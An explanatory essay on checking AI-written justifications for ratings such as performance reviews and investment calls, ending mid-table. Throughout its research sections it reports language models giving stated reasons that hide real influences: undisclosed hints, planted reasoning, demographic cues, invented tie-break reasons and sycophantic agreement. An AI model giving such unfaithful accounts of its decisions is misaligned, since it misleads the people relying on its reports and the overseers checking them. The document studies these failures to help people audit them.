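# AI-written justifications for subjective evaluations, and how to check them

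## What an AI-written justification is and what can be wrong with it

An AI-written justification is a passage in which a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) gives reasons for a judgement of quality or prospects. Managers put such passages into performance reviews, analysts into investment reports, and funders into grant decisions. Sometimes the model also produces the verdict, and sometimes a person has already reached one and wants help explaining it. The two examples below are invented.

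> Dana Reyes had a strong year. She led the billing migration and delivered it two weeks early, keeping three departments aligned throughout. Colleagues consistently describe her as calm under pressure. Her next step is to build her profile with senior stakeholders. Rating: 4 out of 5.

> Norvale Pumps has widened its operating margin for three quarters running as its service business has grown. Management has paid sensible prices for acquisitions, and the order book covers most of next year's expected sales. At 14 times expected earnings, the shares look cheap compared with those of similar companies. The recommendation is to buy.

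Most readers would approve both. Rereading them more carefully would not help much, because the important faults are in how the text relates to things outside it: the evidence, the process that produced the verdict, and the real quality of Dana's work or Norvale's shares.

Both are *subjective evaluations*, meaning judgements of quality or prospects that no agreed measurement can settle. "A strong year" is a subjective evaluation, whereas Dana's sales total, if she had one, would not be. The *rating* is the verdict, which can be a score, category, ranking or recommendation. Here, the ratings are "4 out of 5" and "buy". The *rationale* is the text offered as the reasons for the rating. The *record* is the evidence available at the time of the rating, such as project plans, meeting notes and feedback emails for Dana, and accounts, price data and transcripts of calls with management for Norvale.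 The person who reads the rationale often lacks access to the record or the time to read it.

### Four ways to fail behind a convincing text

*Plausibility* is how convincing a rationale is to its reader. It depends on the reader as well as the text, so a manager who already likes Dana will need less convincing. A reader who finds a rationale plausible may also believe that the evidence supports it, that it gives the real reasons for the rating, and that the rating is a good one. Any of these beliefs can be false while the others are true.

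*Support* is the degree to which the record backs up the claims in the rationale. Suppose the meeting notes show that a colleague led the billing migration while Dana ran the testing, and that the line about her calmness rests on a single email. Two claims in her review then go further than the evidence. The rating may still be fair, since a panel that knew her work well might also give her a 4. The stated reasons may also be the ones that produced the rating. For example, the model may have misread the notes, taken her for the project lead, and given her a higher score because of it.

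*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the factors named in the rationale are the ones that produced the rating. Suppose every sentence about Norvale matches its accounts, but the analyst had pasted the firm's previous report, headed "buy", into the prompt. Without that heading, the model recommends "hold" on the same figures. The margins and the order book in the rationale are real, but they did not decide the rating. Comparing the rationale with the accounts line by line will not reveal this, and the shares may do well anyway.

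Research on interpreting AI models commonly distinguishes plausible reasons from faithful ones. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, applies this distinction to the use of language models to explain why people choose as they do. He describes a system in which a predictor gets the choice right, perhaps from mere correlations, and a narrator then adds a persuasive psychological explanation. If judges score the output on how reasonable it sounds, this system can do as well as one whose account tracks the actual cause. Wang's is a position paper and reports no new experiment, but its argument applies fairly directly to reviews and stock recommendations.

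*Reliability* is whether the same case gets the same rating when it is rated again or by another rater. Suppose the model rates Dana's record five times and gives scores of 4, 3, 4, 3 and 3. The rationale emphasizes the early delivery when the score is 4 and a complaint from the finance department when it is 3. Every claim is accurate, and each factor did lead to the score it came with. Someone would have to compare the five reviews to notice the inconsistency, and Dana will see only one of them.

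*Validity* is whether the rating tracks the quality or outcome it is meant to judge. The model could recommend "buy" for Norvale on every run and give accurate reasons that did drive the recommendation. The recommendation would still be worthless if reading margins, order books and earnings multiples in this way does not help to pick shares that do well. A few hundred past recommendations might be enough to show that it doesn't, but one bad year for Norvale would not. Dana's rating is harder to check, because there is no later figure we could use to settle whether she deserved a 4.

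Validity depends partly on reliability. A score that changes between 3 and 4 from run to run cannot be right every time, although the average of many runs may be close to the correct score.

A justification can also be accurate, faithful and fair without being plausible. Take a performance review that reads "Ran migration testing, project two weeks early, one complaint from finance. 4." It might have the first three qualities, but most HR departments would send it back.

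| What fails | Example (invented) | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Dana ran the testing; her review credits her with leading the project | Compare each claim with the record |
| Faithfulness | An old "buy" heading, absent from the stated reasons, decides the Norvale recommendation | Change or remove one input and see whether the rating moves |
| Reliability | Five runs on Dana's record give 4, 3, 4, 3, 3 | Rate the same case again, and have a second rater do it |
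| Validity | "Buy" views reached this way do no better than "hold" views | Compare many past ratings with later results or with expert judgement |

### Where these texts are in use

Large employers have already built tools that draft performance reviews. Dellarocas (2026) lists three in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*, a May essay in *Harvard Business Review*. Citi's Performance Assist pulls data from across the bank to draft evaluations, JPMorgan's LLM Suite helps with year-end reviews, and an assistant at Boston Consulting Group reportedly cuts the time spent writing reviews by 40%. JPMorgan leaves pay and bonus decisions to managers, according to the business magazine Raconteur. A persuasive draft can still influence a manager who reads it before setting a bonus.

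Employees also use AI to draft reviews of their own work. Disney encourages this and supplies sample prompts, according to The Business Times' *Go ahead, let AI write your performance review*. If a manager also uses AI, the manager's review may rest partly on an employee's AI-drafted account of the same year.

In investment research, AI tools come bundled with the data. In December 2023, the financial data vendor FactSet gave existing subscribers an AI platform called Mercury at no extra cost. Mercury answers plain-language questions from FactSet's databases and produces charts and pitchbooks. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, found that the share of US analysts' reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after the launch. Those percentages measure exposure to Mercury, since an analyst can cite FactSet without using the tool. Reports that cite other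 vendors may have been written with help from ChatGPT.

Estimates of how many managers use AI for reviews are uncertain, and most come from companies with something to sell. The highest are in *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, by the résumé-writing site Resume Builder, which commissioned an online poll of 1,342 US managers in June 2025. In the poll, 6 in 10 said they rely on AI for decisions about the people who report to them. Resume Builder also gives a figure of 91% for assessing performance, but that appears to be a share of managers who already use AI on their teams. It would be a little over half of the whole sample. The poll included only managers with at least an associate degree and a household income of at least $75,000, at companies with more than 11 employees.

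ZeroBounce, an email company, surveyed 250 managers in 2025 for *When AI Sends the Layoff Email* and found that 41% had used AI to draft or revise a performance review. Headway, which sells a self-improvement app, later surveyed 1,000 managers and found that 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. These results don't show a trend, because the two companies asked different people different questions, but TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* apparently compares them when it reports a slight fall from 41% a year before.

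Employers report much less. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, which sells training in AI, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. Of 1,908 respondents (the methodology note gives 1,722), 39% had AI in their HR function. Recruiting was the most common area, at 27%. Performance management was not among the top four, the last of which was at 14%.

Much of the gap probably exists because the surveys measured different things. SHRM asked HR staff what their departments had adopted, but a manager can paste notes into a public chatbot without HR adopting any tool. The Predictive Index, which sells workplace assessments, surveyed 399 managers and found that 44% had entered employees' names and performance details into public AI tools, CIO Dive reported. Only 45% of the organisations it surveyed had a written policy on AI in performance management. An auditor who looks only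 at the software an employer has bought will therefore miss much of the AI use.

None of these numbers separates light editing from handing over the judgement. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) notes that managers in the Resume Builder data might be organising their notes or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next. The difference matters a lot to someone checking a review, who can question a manager about her reasons if she only asked for better grammar, but may find she has none of her own if she asked for both the rating and the reasons.

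### People invent reasons too

It would be unfair to expect an AI draft to include every influence on an evaluation, since managers can't reliably do that either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The share of shoppers choosing each pair rose from left to right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%), so position had a strong effect. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they suggested it, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

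For *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time on about 13% of those trials, or no more than 26% if suspicions voiced afterwards are included. On the other trials, they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters compared these explanations with those people gave for their real choices, and found no difference in how specific, emotional or certain they were.

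That last result matters most to anyone who reviews rationales, because it means that a made-up reason need not look any different from a real one. The experiments are a limited guide to offices, since choosing a face takes seconds and has no consequences, whereas a manager has months to observe Dana and can keep notes. Still, managers also forget, have favourites and differ in how they rate people. Experiments on language models' accounts of their own answers have found similar gaps between stated and actual reasons, and Wang cites the human findings to argue that language models inherit the problem. It therefore makes sense to compare an AI-assisted review with the one an ordinary, busy manager would have written alone.

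### The case for AI drafting, and its limits

AI drafting has real advantages over that busy manager. It saves time, if Boston Consulting Group's self-reported figure of 40% is anywhere near right. It makes reviews more consistent in form, so Dana's prospects depend less on how well her manager writes. It can also bring in evidence that one person would not have gathered. Lynda Gratton, a professor at London Business School, told Axios that AI can help combine employee feedback and highlight patterns across team assessments.

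Dellarocas, who teaches information systems at Boston University, accepts much of this but thinks most companies are wasting the opportunity. He argues that traditional reviews were already weak because managers describe identical performance in very different ways and miss contributions that don't show up in metrics, such as mentoring or talking a team out of a bad plan. A drafting tool fixes neither problem. The manager still sees only part of an employee's work, and now every review is written in the same fluent, confident voice. Readers could sometimes tell careful assessment from generic praise by how it was written, but that is becoming harder.

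Dellarocas would have companies use the same software to find evidence. Instead of asking for a paragraph on an employee's strategic thinking, the manager asks for the memo in which the employee caught a flawed assumption. Each item links to its source document, private messages are excluded, and the software never produces a rating. Dellarocas argues for this method but reports no trial of it. His sample prompt asks for examples where the employee changed a project's direction or helped someone solve a problem, and he would let employees choose which items go into the review. Both steps favour flattering material, so a manager who wants a fair record also has to search for missed deadlines.

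More evidence also takes more reading. Xue and colleagues studied 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024, comparing how reports that cite FactSet and reports that do not changed after Mercury's launch. After the launch, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics, used 21% more analytical methods and were more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. However, their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to the others. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. It was weak or absent among analysts with lighter workloads.

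To test whether poorer information was the cause, Xue and colleagues trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the same report contents, company fundamentals and recent consensus forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall, even in the heavy-workload cases, which suggests that the analysts' attention was the bottleneck. The study infers AI use from citations, so it cannot show how any one analyst used the tool. But it suggests that a longer and better-sourced report is weak evidence of better judgement, particularly when its author has several reports due the same day.

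## Why models write reasons that go beyond the evidence

A language model writes both a rating and its rationale one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token from those likely to follow the text so far, which includes the instructions, the record, anything else the user pasted in, and its own output. No separate step looks up why Dana got a 4. If her manager asks, the model writes the answer the same way, and its training has made it good at producing text that people accept as a reason.

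### What the order of rating and reasons allows

Suppose the prompt asks for the rating first. The model writes "4", then writes a rationale with both the record and the 4 in view. The probability of any particular review is

P(rating | record) × P(rationale | record, rating)

where the bar means "given". The rationale comes in only at the second step, so it can't have influenced the rating. It may still be accurate, because whatever in the record pushed towards a 4 is still there to describe. But if the model had happened to write "3", it would have gone on to explain a 3 from the same record.

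Asking for reasons first gives

P(rationale | record) × P(rating | record, rationale)

and now the reasons can affect the rating. An experiment by Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, shows that written reasoning can have a large effect. They used three open reasoning models, which write out a working-out, or trace, before their visible answer. Asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models almost always listed Einstein. The experimenters then inserted a sentence into the trace saying that he should be left out. Across 50 questions of this kind, the expected name appeared in over 99% of ordinary answers and in only 7% to 44% after the insertion, depending on the model and the wording.

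Even when an ordinary review gives its reasons before its rating, those reasons may not have determined the rating. The model can see the whole record while writing both, including any heading or name that ought not to count. An old "buy" heading can influence which facts about Norvale the model mentions (the order book, say, and not the debt) and how favourably it words them, and those reasons then lead to a "buy" recommendation. A rationale can also cite retrieved facts that had no effect on the rating.

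Wang cites evidence that reasoning models sometimes settle on an answer before they have written much of their reasoning. Even when a review puts its rating last, the model may have settled on that rating near the start of its trace.

In a third arrangement, the manager supplies a rating, such as a 4, and asks the model to justify it from the record. Nothing in this process tests whether the rating was right. The manager may have had good reasons for it, but unless she put them in the prompt, the model's rationale can match them only by luck. One way to keep a rating from influencing the evidence used to support it is an evidence lock, in which someone writes and freezes the evidence notes before any rating exists.

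### Thin records and evident wishes

A review form has fields for strengths, an area for growth and a rating, whether or not the record contains anything about them. If Dana's file holds only a project plan and two emails, a model will probably fill the form with what reviews usually contain. Advice to build her profile with senior stakeholders, for example, is hard to refute because it would suit many of her colleagues.

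Models often answer when they lack the information to do so. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), cites work in which models kept predicting a text's sentiment after researchers had removed every word that conveyed it. The paper also discusses work in which models answered questions whose answers were not in the input.

Models can also give reasons that go beyond the evidence when two candidates are equally qualified. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés with the same job qualifications but different signals of race or gender, and allowed models to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time and GPT-5 98%, but Gemma 3 12B declined only 37% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 18%. Some of the justifications the researchers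 read acknowledged that the candidates were equally qualified, then gave an untrue reason for picking one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Castleman and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Their results suggest that it is worth including a "not enough evidence" option on a form, at least with the stronger models.

Models can also go beyond the evidence to match what the user seems to want. Developers tune models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to reward agreement, so models learn to agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. A manager who types "Dana has been a star this year, can you help with her review?" has nearly supplied a rating. She is also unlikely to notice the effect, because the draft will match her opinion.

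### Planting an influence and looking for it in the reasons

Researchers can test for such influences by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the addition. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggesting an answer in the prompt could change a model's answers without its step-by-step reasoning ever mentioning the suggestion. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, using six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes that study as the most comprehensive up to then, but notes that existing evaluations had each tested no more than four models.

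In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in 9,154 trials in December 2025. Most of the multiple-choice questions included a hint, such as a statement that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that chose the hinted option had probably followed the hint, although some of these choices will have been ordinary mistakes.

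Under ordinary prompting, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report. In the main experiment, models chose the hinted answer 1,281 times, and their reasoning did not mention the hint in 382 of those cases (30%). The 30% figure is probably too low for everyday use, because it pools all the conditions, including one in which the prompt told models to report any hints and every reply did.

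In a smaller run, models chose the hinted answer 45.5% of the time when the hint was a user's belief and 40.9% when it was a textbook. Their reasoning mentioned the textbook in 71.8% of trials but the user's belief in only 43.6%. This is the study's most worrying comparison for anyone drafting a review, because a manager's opinion of Dana is much closer to a user's belief than to a textbook.

Simple instructions did not fix the problem. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning barely changed how often they mentioned the hints (21.8%). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100% in the main experiment, but 68.2% of replies to questions with no hint also reported one. In another run with the same instruction, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and models chose the hinted answer more often (53.2%, up from 29.5%). Adding "disclose anything that influenced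 you" to a review prompt may therefore produce a list of influences that is no more reliable than the review.

Mehta also asked models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. In the ordinary condition 99.4% of replies said yes, and Mehta concludes that the earlier silence was deliberate omission. That conclusion is doubtful because models also reported hints where there were none, so they may say yes to a leading question too. Software counted mentions of hints by matching words and phrases, including some as common as "note that", and nobody checked a sample by hand. Mehta's tables also conflict, since one lists 317 trials in which the model followed a hint and later denied seeing it, while another allows at most about 33 denials in total. Mehta recommends trusting the relative patterns more than the exact percentages, which seems right.

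Hao and colleagues had more control over the cause because they wrote the reasoning themselves. After inserting it, they asked the models why the expected name was missing. When the inserted reason was absurd (hatred of humans), the three models gave it in 1%, 5% and 18% of replies. When it was presentable (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name), they gave it in 14%, 35% and 71%. Other replies offered unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover a diversity of fields. The experimenters asked the question even when the name had stayed on the list, so these rates somewhat understate how often models acknowledged a real effect, but the gap between the absurd and the presentable reason is still large for all three. When a model justifies a score of 3, "Finance complained about the handover" is a more presentable reason than "the manager's opening sentence sounded lukewarm".

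### Hiring decisions that move while the reasons do not

Hiring is closer to performance reviews than trivia questions and lists are, and researchers can change a candidate's apparent race or gender while keeping everything else the same. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this with real résumés in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompt also contained realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

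A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the demographic signal changed. The model did not acknowledge the signal in its reasoning for any of them.

In the same study, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only yes or no and the prompt included a description of Meta. Having them reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

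In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for such factors. Their software generates a list of features that might matter and writes paired versions of each application that differ in one of them. It flags a feature if the decisions shift by a statistically significant amount and the model's reasoning cites the feature in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Across seven models and decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, the flagged features shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. They included race and gender, as well as features nobody had thought to test, such as the formality of a loan application.

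A rationale can be accurate and still mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both replies, but treated it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

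Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair, and some of the unmentioned factors may be legitimate. Their software-written edits can also introduce unintended changes, although a filter removed 42% of the proposed features for this reason. Unlike most of the models' reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast's often mentioned demographics, sometimes to call them irrelevant, so the software flagged few hidden factors. This made its reasoning easier to audit but did not show that its decisions were fairer.

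The direction of gender bias differs between models, so a reviewer cannot assume one and correct for it. In an audit of 14 models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured male candidates by 1.92 percentage points, while the models from 2024 or later that had complete gender data favoured female candidates or showed no gap.

### Irrelevant images and investment choices

Zheng (2026), in the working paper *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight OpenAI models choose repeatedly between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that either gains or loses $10. A good stock gains three times in four and a bad one gains one time in four, and the model has to work out from past payoffs which kind it faces. If p is the probability that the stock is good, the stock is worth 10p − 5 dollars on average, so it beats the bond only when p is above 0.8. If p starts at 0.5,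 one gain raises it to 0.75, which is not enough, and a second raises it to 0.9.

Before each choice, the models saw an image, such as a marriage proposal or a team losing a match, and described the past events the image brought to mind. They were told that the image was unrelated to the investment, but they still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones. The probabilities they stated barely changed and stayed close to the correct values, so someone who read only those probabilities would not have noticed the images' effect.

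Zheng's title suggests that the model knows the right answer and acts against it. Timing may explain part of the gap between the probabilities the models stated and the choices they made. The models stated their probabilities at the end of each round, after seeing the payoff, but chose soon after describing the image. When Zheng moved the probability question to directly after the image, the probabilities shifted too. The image had no significant effect once Zheng accounted for the mood of what the model had written about it. That fits a system in which each piece of text depends on what came before, so a cheerful recollection makes the riskier choice more likely.

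The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models. The experiment also compares choices with stated probabilities, not with written rationales, so it is only an analogy for the Norvale report. But when an analyst asks for a view on Norvale, her chat may well contain a gloomy headline about another company, and the model doesn't have to mention it.

Some influences are not in the prompt. Zheng trained versions of GPT-4o-mini on invented restaurant reviews. The version trained on happy reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, and the version trained on unhappy reviews chose it 42% of the time. Reading the prompt or the rationale would not reveal that training caused the difference.

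### Evidence that models can report their reasons

Other experiments had more encouraging results. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos by weighting five features, such as ceiling height and floor area. The researchers drew the weights at random, so the models could not infer them from common sense, and never stated them in training. They then asked the models how heavily each feature counted, in new conversations that included none of the earlier choices.

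The weights the models stated correlated with the weights their choices implied, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This further training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

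Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model judges a case, for instance whether an employee with a given salary and overtime record is likely to leave, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer on a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

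(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictor were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation would score 5 out of a possible 20 points, or 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped the predictor less, even when those models were stronger. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore seems to contain information that another model's explanation lacks.

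Some explanations were much worse than average. Depending on the model, roughly 6% to 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible with the planted-influence experiments because the two kinds of test measure different things. Plunkett and colleagues named the five features and asked for a weight on each. Mayne and colleagues used short profiles whose features are easy to list, and they scored overall prediction. An explanation that names salary and overtime will predict most answers correctly even if it leaves out a cue that changes four decisions in a hundred, which is the kind of cue the hiring tests are designed to detect.

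The two literatures also differ on what goes wrong. Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes and found that misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when education differed between the two cases, but no more common when sex, race or age differed. They conclude that the problem is mostly that models have trouble describing how they use complicated, relevant features, not hidden social bias. That may be true of the larger errors, but this measure would probably miss shifts as small as those Arcuschin and colleagues found.

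The person checking Dana's review can put some trust in the model's account of how it weighed early delivery against the complaint from finance, particularly if she asks about each factor by name. If the account doesn't mention her own opening sentence, that sentence may still have had an effect.

### Whether to treat the reasons as an explanation or an argument

Researchers disagree about whether a model's account of its own decision counts as an explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such accounts reflect real introspection, because the model generates them through the same process as the answer and has no access to information about that process. They also distrust many of the tests used to check these accounts. The same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the result, so a changed answer is not always evidence of what the experimenter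 meant to test.

They propose also judging such accounts by whether people make better decisions with them. A doctor, for example, could use a model's case for and against each diagnosis without believing that it describes how the model works. But they don't think usefulness replaces faithfulness, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

Mayne and colleagues' comparison with other models is evidence against the claim that models have no special access to their own decisions. It also comes close to meeting Wang's requirement that evidence distinguish a real explanation from a persuasive narrator's account. The explanations in Mayne's study beat such narrators on average, which is encouraging, but a manager can infer little from an average about a particular review. Developers have also had trouble measuring whether explanations are faithful. Mayne and colleagues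 quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

How much the dispute matters depends on what the reader will do with the reasons. An analyst deciding whether to buy Norvale can treat the rationale as an argument and check the margins and the order book, without knowing what led the model to its conclusion. But Dana needs to know what determined her rating. If she spends a year building relationships with senior stakeholders on the advice of her review, and the rating was actually based on the complaint from finance, she will have worked on the wrong thing.

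## Fixing the criteria and the evidence before the rating

A model may not mention everything that influenced its rating, even when asked. The first check therefore comes before there is a rating to explain. The order of work is:

1. Write the criteria and the evidence that each level requires.
2. Assemble the record and list what is missing from it.
3. Allow "not enough evidence" as an answer on any criterion.
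4. Write evidence notes with quoted passages, and freeze them.
5. Give the rating.
6. Write the prose from the notes alone.

The last three steps make up the evidence lock. A person or a model can do any of them.

### Criteria, levels and weights

If a form's only criterion is whether Dana "delivers results", the model can choose what that means after reading her file. A more useful form might require, for a 3, that the projects she was responsible for met their agreed dates and, for a 4, that she also solved a problem that would have delayed one. The evidence for either level would be dated plans and notes showing who did what. For Norvale, the analyst should choose the comparison companies before looking at their prices. Otherwise the model can make the shares look cheap by comparing them with expensive ones.

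The criteria also need weights, or some rule for when they conflict. Suppose Dana does well on delivery and badly on handover. If the form doesn't rank the two, the model has to, and it may not mention that it did. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calls this silent value completion. In one test, models judging pairs of answers could prefer an answer only if no criterion counted against it, and could not go by which answer passed more criteria. Some judges picked winners that the rule did not support. Of those picks, 577 stayed the same when the answers swapped places, and all 577 went to the answer that passed more criteria. Counting passes is a reasonable way to decide, but Dana's manager may think that one botched handover outweighs three small successes.

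Once written, the criteria should stay the same for everyone. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a model turn a rubric (a written set of scoring criteria) into a checklist, which they froze and reused for every text. The judge marked each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and software checked the judge's cited evidence against the text. When GPT-4o judged student essays this way, its agreement with human scores was 0.71 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.44 when it simply gave a score. The method was not the best on summaries when Llama models were the judges. It also adjusts its scores using 200 examples that people have already marked, which few managers will have. Hong and colleagues report, however, that this adjustment does not explain all of the gain.

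Even a careful rubric can influence scores in ways its author did not intend. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the numbering of rubric levels, kept their definitions, and converted the scores back afterwards. The change affected every judge to some degree. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rubric's wording predicted verdicts better than chance, even without the text being judged. Some of this predictability may be harmless, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. But a company that rewords or renumbers its scale should be careful about comparing Dana's rating with last year's.

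Scoring one criterion at a time probably also helps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this method, following earlier work on the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others.

### The record, its gaps and its labels

Dana's file might contain a project plan, some minutes and two emails, with nothing from January to March. Whoever assembles the file should record that gap. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether those months went smoothly or the file just has no evidence from them.

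The same person should remove anything that should not count, such as last year's rating or the old "buy" heading on Norvale. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one text in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first text changed by 30 percentage points for factual answers and 16 for creative writing, and the dates never appeared in its reasons. When Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B judged factual answers, the dates often appeared in their reasons, but their choices still moved by 37 and 32 points. The models are no longer recent and each test used only 100 pairs, but hiding a label takes little effort.

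Removing names is often not enough. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with different ethnic groups and genders in Singapore. The models they tested identified ethnicity almost perfectly without names, mostly from the languages. Dana's second language and her choir should therefore stay out of the file unless her job involves them.

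### Room for "not enough evidence"

Without this option, a blank in the record still produces a score. But a model may not use the option even when it is offered. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) let physicians and models abstain when marking medical answers. The physicians abstained more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never did. Abstaining in that study meant that the rater lacked the expertise to judge, not that evidence was missing, so the result may not fully apply here.

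Models also differ, as they did in Castleman and colleagues' résumé experiments. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests models that judge images and text. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL answered "N/A" in nearly half of one class of deliberately flawed cases, while LLaVA-Critic rarely used the option.

A form is therefore safer if it requires a quoted passage for every score and returns "not enough evidence" when there isn't one, rather than leaving the decision to the model. Before using the form, its owner can also run it on an almost empty file to see whether it still produces a rating.

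### Notes, then the rating, then the prose

Each evidence note should quote a passage, name its source and state what the passage leaves open. Three invented notes for Dana might look like this:

| Criterion | Passage | Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | "Migration signed off two weeks early" | Steering minutes, May | Who led the work |
| Handover | "We found three errors after go-live" | Email from finance, June | Whether Dana caused them |
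| Composure | "Dana stayed calm throughout" | Email from one colleague, May | What other colleagues think |

If the notes are written after the rating, the note-taker will tend to look for passages that defend it. To freeze the notes before the rating, someone can save them with a date and a hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if the text does.

The model writes the justification last, from the notes above, because a writer who goes back to the whole file can add persuasive details that played no part in the rating. The notes support the claim that one colleague praised Dana's calmness, but not that colleagues "consistently" do. The model may still make the stronger claim, so someone has to check the finished claims too.

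### An experiment with swapped labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested an evidence lock on five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The dataset contains 1,000 summaries of documents on subjects from business to literature. The judge saw two summaries of the same document and had to pick the better one or call a tie. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92.

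In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to traditional software, and the flipped labels did the reverse. When one model had written both summaries, one of the two "true" labels was wrong. The placebo labels were badges that looked credible but carried no information. In a fifth condition, the judge decided under flipped labels and then saw the "true" ones.

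The plain judge gave a verdict and a brief explanation. The rubric judge did the same but was first told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under the lock, the judge wrote notes on those four criteria with quoted passages, then scored each summary from the notes alone, and then gave a verdict.

*Outcome anchoring* means that verdicts move towards the option that a cue favours. *Rationale anchoring* means that the explanation changes to suit the cue, even if the verdict stays the same. Tapwal and colleagues measure the first as

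outcome anchoring = F ÷ (F + O + T)

where F is the rise, compared with the blind condition, in the share of verdicts for the favoured summary, O is the rise for the other summary, and T is the rise in ties. Any fall counts as zero. The plain judge Zephyr-7B, for example, chose summary 1 in 51% of blind trials and 100% of trials with true labels, so its score is 49 ÷ 49, or 1.

The table below gives the share of verdicts for summary 1, as a range across the five models.

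| | Blind | "True" labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
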